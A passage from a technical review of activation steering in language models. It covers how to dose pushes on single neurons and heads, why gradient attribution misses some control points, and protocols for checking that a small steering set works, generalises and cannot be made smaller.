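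Testing every neuron at the same dose can therefore be misleading. Suppose the stream has length 60 and three neurons have output vectors of length 0.5, 1.5 and 5. Their values of B are 120, 40 and 12. A dose of 20 gives alignments of 0.16, 0.45 and 0.86. If the behaviour flips at 0.3 and the text collapses at 0.83, the first neuron seems to do nothing, the second works and the third seems only to destroy the text. Yet all three might work if each received a dose of half its own B.

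The account also explains why some neurons can't work at any dose. Near the top of a model, too few layers may remain to turn the push into a change of behaviour. Gemma 2 and 3 normalise the output of the feed-forward neurons before adding it to the residual stream. This limits the alignment a single neuron can produce by its own activation to about 0.19.

### How well the window can be forecast

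*Leverage Is Not Reach* acknowledges that its account of control, in which the flip must come before the collapse, is close to a definition. The account becomes a theory only if someone can predict both thresholds before intervening on the neuron.

The collapse threshold is the easier of the two. In tests on randomly chosen neurons, the average collapse dose was between 1.37 and 1.79 times B in seven of eight models, and 0.31 times B in the eighth, Gemma-3-4B. Nearly all the length of Gemma's residual stream lies along one dimension, so a modest push in another direction can overwhelm the rest of the information in the stream. AxBench used only Gemma 2 models. If they are similarly fragile, AxBench may underestimate how well added directions steer other models.

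The threshold for flipping a behaviour has to be measured. It was about 0.3 for the language and arithmetic switches and higher for other behaviours, and it also varied with the layer and the length of the answer.

For 15 neurons not used to develop the account, *Leverage Is Not Reach* predicted in advance whether a window existed and where the text would collapse. Eleven of the yes-or-no predictions were right, but predicting "yes" every time would have got ten right. The result is therefore almost no evidence that the method can pick out the neurons that work.

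The predicted collapse thresholds had a mean error of 0.14 on the alignment scale, or about 0.07 without the last fifth of the layers. The paper presents this as its main result, but small differences in alignment can correspond to large differences in dose. A collapse dose of 1.37B corresponds to an alignment of 0.81, and 1.79B to 0.87. An error of 0.14 is more than twice that gap in alignment, so the forecast can separate Gemma from the other models but would be unreliable for ranking the others. It is still useful for choosing a range of doses to test.

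The *Neuron Persona Library* used almost the same unit of dose. It started at 1.25 times B and stepped down to 1, 0.75 and 0.5 only while the replies were incoherent. It averaged 2.1 replies per push, with at most three retries each, so at least 38% of the pushes must have produced incoherent text at the first dose. This is consistent with coherence collapsing around that dose. Since the library keeps the strongest coherent reply, it doesn't show the smallest push that would have shifted behaviour.

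A larger dose can also change the kind of effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a model do a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task but steer for an unrelated one when added together. These vectors were trained to produce such effects, so they show that the effects are possible but not how often they happen in ordinary steering. They are still a good reason to test the exact dose and combination planned.

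### Why gradients missed working neurons

Gradient attribution did badly at finding the two neurons above. It ranked the language neuron in the bottom few percent and the multiplication neuron last in a pool of 61.

One reason is that the gradient score is proportional to the length of the output vector. Among neurons in the same layer, it favours those with long output vectors, which have a small B and collapse at low doses. Calculating the score per multiple of B instead of per unit of activation would remove this bias.

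The more important reason is that the effect of a push needn't grow in proportion to its size. For a moderate dose t, the change in the score is roughly

αt + ½βt²

where α is the gradient along the neuron's output vector and β is the curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the push grows. Suppose that one neuron has α = 0.5 and β = 0, and another has α = 0 and β = 0.4. At a dose of 0.1, their effects are 0.05 and 0.002. At a dose of 5, they are 2.5 and 5. A gradient ranking puts the second neuron last, although it is the better control point for a large change.

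*Leverage Is Not Reach* found this pattern in the multiplication neuron, which had a near-zero gradient but the highest curvature in the pool. Its output vector has little immediate effect on the relevant words, but later layers amplify it. A search by promoted words would probably miss it too.

Ranking neurons by curvature does not reliably find the ones that shift behaviour. In a scan of 200 neurons, it ranked some Qwen neurons highly even though pushing them had no effect. A contrast between prompts identified the multiplication neuron, which was then tested at several doses.

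This evidence covers only the simplest gradient method, which measures how an infinitely small push affects the next token. *Leverage Is Not Reach* makes no claim about methods that average gradients over a range of push sizes or measure the effect on a whole answer, and these might do better.

### Counting objects with one attention head

Gradients look much more useful in *AROMA* (Zhang, 2026), a study of how Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct counts objects in images. The model has attention heads that bring information from the image into the text. Zhang screened 256 of these heads for an effect on the count and found seven candidates. A head passed if scaling down its output lowered the model's average estimate and scaling it up raised the estimate.

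Halving the main head's output lowered the estimate on 91% of 300 images, and multiplying it by 1.5 raised the estimate on 91%. Six of the seven candidates passed again on 300 new images.

Zhang used gradients to find which directions in the main head's 128-number output most affect the estimate. For each image, the gradient g shows how the estimate responds to a small change in each number. Averaging the matrix ggᵀ over the images gives a matrix much like a Gramian, but it shows which directions change the estimate most rather than which directions the inputs can reach. Four of the 128 dimensions accounted for 89.82% of the sensitivity but typically contained only 9.52% of the head's activity, measured by squared size.

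A method that looks for large activity would therefore overlook them. Because they make up only about 31% of the output's length, doubling them moves the head's output about 31% as far as doubling the whole head. With this smaller push, the model counted correctly on 33% of the images in a development set. When Zhang enlarged the push to match the whole head's, accuracy rose to 53%, slightly above the 51% from scaling the whole head. Pushes of the same size in random sets of four dimensions averaged 27% accuracy, so the choice of directions made a large difference.

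On 2,000 new images, steering the four dimensions raised accuracy from 50.25% to 58.25%. Scaling the whole head in the same situations reached 57.25%, so narrowing the intervention to four dimensions added one percentage point. Most of the benefit thus came from the head and from a separate controller that decided for each image whether to raise or lower the count and by how much.

That controller worked less well outside the artificial images it was trained on. On photographs it lowered accuracy by about 3 points, because the model's usual error there was counting too many objects instead of too few. Correcting that error would have required adjusting the same control point in the opposite direction.

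### Small steps with a fresh gradient

Zhang also tested how well gradients predict the effect of an edit. For edits at 5% of the standard size, the predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.99, and every prediction had the right sign. At 20%, the correlation was still 0.94, but the errors in the predicted size of the change were larger.

To make larger changes, Zhang's method moves the head's output in steps. Let m be the score of the leading wrong number minus the score of the target number, and let q be the gradient of m within the four dimensions. The smallest step that should make the scores equal is

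−(m / ‖q‖²) q

This is the minimum-energy formula from the previous section, applied to one head. If m is 2 and q has length 0.5, the step has length 4. The prediction is unreliable over that distance, so the method limits the length of each step, runs the model again, and recalculates m and q.

Zhang tried this on 112 images where the model had miscounted, giving the method the right answer each time. Within 20 steps, it corrected the count on 81.25% of them. Taking steps of the same lengths but always in the original direction corrected only 15.18%. The gradient gave a good direction at each point, but the best direction changed along the way.

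These results come from using the right answer as the target, so they measure whether the head can produce the right number but not whether the method improves counting in practice. When Zhang used the model's second choice as the target, the method edited only 63 of the inputs, and accuracy over 7,992 photographs rose by about 0.6 percentage points.

The findings on gradients are compatible. Zhang first showed that scaling the head's output shifts behaviour, then used gradients to choose directions inside the head. *Leverage Is Not Reach* tested whether gradients could find the neuron. A near-zero gradient can accurately predict the effect of a tiny push without predicting the effect of one that turns the stream by 17 degrees.

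Measuring gradients at a larger dose would reveal some of the missed neurons, but it would require a separate run for each neuron pushed. With no push, one backward pass covers all 459,000 neurons, which is the main advantage of attribution. Pushing each neuron at a useful dose and measuring the effect directly would take about as much compute as finding its gradient partway through a push. A sensible compromise is to screen with both contrasts and gradients, since each can find units that the other misses, and to recompute gradients only when steering the units that pass.

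### What driver-node methods would have chosen

The multiplication neuron is in Llama-3.1-8B, the model used for the earlier driver-node counts. In the count that treats the residual stream as new nodes at every layer, any 10,240 of a layer's 14,336 neurons can be the drivers. A random set of that size has a 71% chance of including the multiplication neuron, the same as for any other neuron in the layer.

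Neither the count that gives a single control signal nor the feedback vertex method requires choosing a neuron, because both can act directly on the residual stream. Methods based on wiring also wouldn't distinguish the seven counting heads from the other 249 if each head reads from and writes to the same places as its neighbours.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested this on a real model, and the earlier search of preprints found no driver-node count to test. Driver nodes would probably do no better than randomly chosen neurons.

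Control methods that use the weights would be a more serious competitor. A fair test would take one harmless behaviour, such as switching from addition to multiplication, and choose 50 neurons in each of four ways: by contrast between prompts, by gradient per multiple of B, by a Gramian calculated from the weights, and at random. Pushing each neuron by 0.3, 0.6 and 1 times its own B would show which method finds the most neurons that shift the behaviour, and whether a method that does well with small pushes also does well with large ones.

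## Checking that a small set works and cannot be made smaller

A small set of components may pass a screen by luck, because changing them disrupts the model in general, or because they work only on the prompts used to find them. The protocol below checks for each of these problems and then tests whether any components can be removed.

| Step | Failure it catches |
| --- | --- |
| Fix the target, dose rule and pass mark before testing | Picking whichever result looks best |
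| Use unseen prompts and look at each one | Effects that don't transfer, or that reverse on some prompts |
| Compare with random sets matched in size and strength | An effect that any disturbance would have |
| Compare with a dense steering vector and a plain prompt | A small set that does worse than an easier method |
| Sweep the dose | Rejecting a good set because it had the wrong dose |
| Measure unrelated abilities | Damage that the target score misses |
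| Remove members, singly and in groups | Members that add nothing |
| Search for other sets | Mistaking one working set for the only one |

### Choices to make before the test

Anyone who tries enough layers, doses and scores will find a combination that passes by chance. If each of 20 useless sets has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) guarded against this when steering four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Raj chose a layer on one set of questions, then chose the dose with the largest effect that kept losses on three general ability tests within a limit. With both choices fixed, the effects on new questions closely followed the earlier ones, with a rank correlation of 0.945.

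The limit on lost ability was harder to meet. When the permitted loss was 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both the behaviour and the ability checks on new data. That share rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5. Some failures at 1 point may be noise, because Raj required the whole confidence interval to stay within the limit. If an intervention changed 4% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, its interval would reach about 1 point below zero, so it could fail without lowering overall accuracy.

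The dose rule should also cover what happens to the doses when the set shrinks. If the remaining components get new doses but the original set never did, the comparison favours the smaller set.

### Prompts on which steering fails or reverses

Steering that works on average can still backfire on some prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of training prompt. All seven types helped on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples. Tan and colleagues (2024) had already found that some behaviours couldn't be steered at all and that vectors often failed when the prompts changed. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found an early warning sign in the training examples. Across 36 sets of questions,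 steering was less reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in less similar directions.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy on 128 questions. The model's score for the desired answer rose by 4.23 on average, but it fell by 1.5 or more on at least seven questions.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) seems more encouraging. Its vectors make models perform simple tasks, such as putting a verb into the past tense, and average accuracy fell below the unsteered level in at most 1% of cases. But this figure compares averages, so it doesn't rule out reversals on individual prompts. A tester should report both the average and the share of prompts that got worse.

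Unseen prompts of the same kind are also an easier test than a new task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tuned vectors for writing styles in one setting, then used them for summaries and emails. In both models tested, second-person narration and headers transferred poorly, while a tweet-like style became much stronger. The same steering strength can therefore be too weak for one task and too strong for another.

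Comparing vectors cannot replace this test. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that one vector for Gemma-3 12B worked on other datasets even though it pointed in a different direction from the vectors built on those datasets. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately similar but had no effect.

Small sets of neurons can be even more specific. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Answering "Scar" requires first identifying the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on a prompt asking only for the main character. In the *Lion King* example, this made Simba a more likely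 answer than Scar, and similar replacements reversed the order of the two answers on 28 of 32 questions.

The chosen neurons had similar effects when Yavuz reworded the question. They reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 152 to 189% on the question they were chosen for, where anything over 100% reverses the preference, but by only 9 to 18% on other questions. This is reasonable for Simba, but a set that is supposed to make a model answer in French should work on any question.

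### Random sets, a dense vector and a plain prompt

A push in a random direction can also change behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards or away from social events in stories. At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The intended direction had a much larger effect, but a single random direction doesn't show how much random directions vary. If a chosen set were no better than a random one, it would have a 1% chance of beating all of 99 random sets.

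Luo and colleagues argue for matching controls by their effect on unrelated text, because two pushes of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. They compared their vector with 320 directions of each of three kinds, all scaled to change the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount:

| Comparison directions | 95% had an effect below | Number that beat the vector's 4.23 |
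| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of the model's activity | 3.84 | 0 |
| Built from the same examples with labels swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 |

Fully random directions are easy to beat because nearly all are close to perpendicular to the vector. Label-swapped directions are a harder comparison, but random swaps sometimes rebuild almost the same vector. All four label-swapped directions that beat the vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it. For neurons, a reasonable equivalent is to draw random sets from the same layers, give each neuron the same multiple of its own B (the dose unit from the previous section), and check that the sets disturb unrelated text about equally.

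Comparing a chosen set with random sets can miss one kind of failure, even when there are many random sets. In a separate test, Yavuz set 12 chosen neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, nothing changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any answer, not information about a particular city. Copying in activations from unrelated prompts is a useful extra control.

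Comparing the small set with a dense steering vector at the same layers helps to explain why the small set fails. If the dense vector fails too, the problem is probably the target or the layers. If the dense vector succeeds on 95% of prompts and the small set on 84%, using fewer components lowers the success rate by 11 percentage points. Comparing against the plain prompt shows whether steering is worthwhile, since prompting beat every steering method in AxBench.

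### Dose and unrelated abilities

The main result should use the dose chosen in advance, but a sweep from very small doses up to the dose where the text breaks down shows how far the dose can vary and still work. A neuron that flips a behaviour only just below that upper limit is a poor control point, even if it does well at one carefully chosen dose.

The ability tests should include some that were not used to choose the dose. Raj found that settings could pass the three protected tests and still damage other abilities, and that effects on multiple-choice questions transferred unevenly to free writing.

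The tests a set needs also depend on the size of its components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a task, in five models. Removing circuits made of large components did more damage than removing random sets of the same size, but circuits for different tasks contained largely the same feed-forward blocks. Circuits of single neurons were specific to their task but varied from one example to the next. It is therefore especially important to test sets of large components on unrelated tasks and sets of single neurons on new prompts.

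### Removing members

In an invented example, pushing four components, A to D, makes a model answer in French on 84 of 100 unseen English prompts. "Removing" a component here means no longer pushing it, so it works as usual again.

| Components pushed | French answers out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C and D | 84 |
| B, C and D | 83 |
| A, C and D | 81 |
| A, B and D | 52 |
| A, B and C | 47 |
| C and D | 80 |
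| C | 44 |
| D | 49 |

With a tolerance of five points, a set must score at least 79. Removing either A or B lowers the score only slightly, and C and D alone still reach 80, so C and D are enough. They had to be tested without both A and B because A and B might have been substitutes for each other, in which case removing both could have lowered the score much more than removing either one.

Neither C nor D is enough alone. The scores of 52 and 47 suggest this but don't prove it, because A and B might have been interfering with the remaining component. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a small example of how removing one component at a time can mislead. One component carries the right answer, and two others carry the same irrelevant signal, which cancels out when both are present. Removing only one of these two makes the answer wrong, but removing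 both leaves it right. Yavuz's first check had to be corrected for this reason, because it removed only one neuron at a time.

The sample is also small. Suppose the pair fails on six prompts where all four components worked, and works on two where the four failed. The loss is then 4 points, but the 95% confidence interval is about −1.5 to 9.5. If the true loss is 4 points, showing with 95% confidence that it is below 5 would take about 2,100 prompts.

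Yavuz tested every subset of 12 neurons, which takes 4,096 runs per prompt. Four neurons or fewer were enough in 21 of the 28 cases where the full set flipped the preference, and a single neuron was enough in eight.

### When other components compensate

Ablation, a different kind of removal, silences a component inside the model to test whether it is necessary. It can make an important component look useless because other components make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer causes another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair in models of various sizes and families, though the repair was usually incomplete.

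*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of compensation in GPT-2-small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much to this prediction, yet removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

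To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, then ranked heads by how much their effect grew. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

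Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that the backups were active all along. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Many later neurons counteracted these core neurons even in the intact model, so weakening the core signal also weakened that counteracting effect.

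Let λ be the strength of the core signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value it would have on the opposite kind of statement. Ahmad and colleagues found that a later neuron's contribution to the right verdict is roughly linear in λ. For example, if the contribution is 1 − 3λ, it is −2 normally, 1 when the core signal is neutral and 4 when it is reversed. Someone who compared only the normal and reversed cases might conclude that a backup had switched on. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these worked against the core.

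Setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal. If its activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, the neutral value is 5. On the same scale, setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives λ = −5, a greatly exaggerated signal for "false".

The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from one task, with a smaller check on the GPT-2 heads, so it may not cover all self-repair. Under either explanation, a tester should ablate suspected backups together with the main set and try both zero and a neutral value as replacement values.

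### Other sets, and sets that are necessary

The tester can look for alternatives by repeating the search with the members of the first set excluded. In the invented example, this finds components E and F, which together give 79 French answers. That just reaches the pass mark, so C and D are not the only small set that works. Similarly, more than one set of driver nodes can control the same wiring diagram.

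In 17 of 28 cases, Yavuz found pairs of non-overlapping subsets that each flipped the preference, even though the search covered only 12 neurons per question. Such pairs were much more common when the model was less sure of its original answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was more sure (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between less sure and more sure after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because a weak preference is easier to overturn.

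Other evidence also suggests that different circuits can explain the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested every candidate circuit in small networks and found several that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that this also happens in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. The proof relies on the number of possible subsets. Thirty components have about a billion subsets, so if the subsets' effects on a score differ by at most 20 points, many must have almost the same effect.

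Having alternatives is convenient for steering, because one can choose the set with the fewest side effects. But it also means that a set can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, C and D are sufficient because pushing them usually produces French, but they are not necessary because E and F can produce it without them.

A separate test would check whether the model normally uses C and D to write French. The tester would ask for French in the prompt, silence C and D, and see whether the model still writes French. The worm experiments ran this kind of test by killing PDB. Because of self-repair, the model may still write French even if it normally uses C and D. GPT-2, for example, uses the three main heads but can mostly do the task without them.

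*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) uses stricter definitions. A sufficient circuit must reproduce the behaviour with the rest of the network switched off, whereas steering leaves the rest running. A necessary set must share at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so that removing the set breaks them all. If {C, D} and {E, F} were both sufficient circuits in this sense, a necessary set would need at least one member of each pair.

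### How hard it is to find the smallest set

Adolfi and colleagues studied multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks like the feed-forward parts of a transformer. The problem closest to steering is to find at most k neurons that, when held at a given value, change the network's output on one input. This is NP-hard, although checking a proposed set takes one run of the network. The same is true of finding a small sufficient circuit for one input, or a small set to ablate.

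Finding a small circuit that is sufficient for every possible input is even harder, because checking just one candidate means ruling out failure on all inputs. Finding a small necessary set is also NP-hard. Using a shallow network or accepting an approximate answer generally doesn't help, since no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Counting sufficient circuits is intractable too, so a search may find an alternative to a given set but can rarely establish that none exists.

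These are worst-case results, and trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

Weaker claims about a set are much easier to check. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. For a shortlist of 50 components, the approximate number of tests per prompt is:

| Claim | Tests |
| --- | --- |
| At least one member can't be dropped | 6 |
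| No single member can be dropped | Up to 1,275 |
| No group of members can be dropped | 2ᵏ for a set of k members, or 4,096 for 12 |
| No smaller set on the shortlist works | 20,875 for a set of four |

The easiest claim, that a working set's last neuron can't be dropped, needs few tests because a search can halve the ranked list of neurons each time. Copying every activation from a run that answers in French reproduces the French answer, and copying none leaves the answer in English, so somewhere in the list, copying one more neuron must change the answer to French. Finding such a point among 459,000 neurons takes about 19 tests. The neurons up to that point form a working set that needs its last member, though many of the others may be unnecessary.

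The third claim takes fewer tests to check if adding components never stops a working set from working. In that case, going through the shortlist once and dropping each component that isn't needed leaves a set from which no group can be dropped. Steering doesn't meet this condition, because steering one component too many can turn French output into gibberish.

All these tests cover only the inputs tried. Hadad and colleagues used mathematical verification to prove that some circuits in small image-recognition networks work for every image within a small distance of the tested ones. Of the circuits found by ordinary testing, only 10 to 47% met this standard, depending on the dataset. Finding a circuit with such a proof took 3 to 50 minutes on average, while ordinary testing took less than a second, and the method doesn't yet scale to large language models.

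When a set is very small, testing every smaller set can still show whether a smaller one works. C and D are the smallest set that works if no single component in the model reaches 79. The *Neuron Persona Library* shows that testing every neuron individually is feasible, at least for one prompt and a few doses. A set of three would also require testing every pair, which is impractical in a large model.
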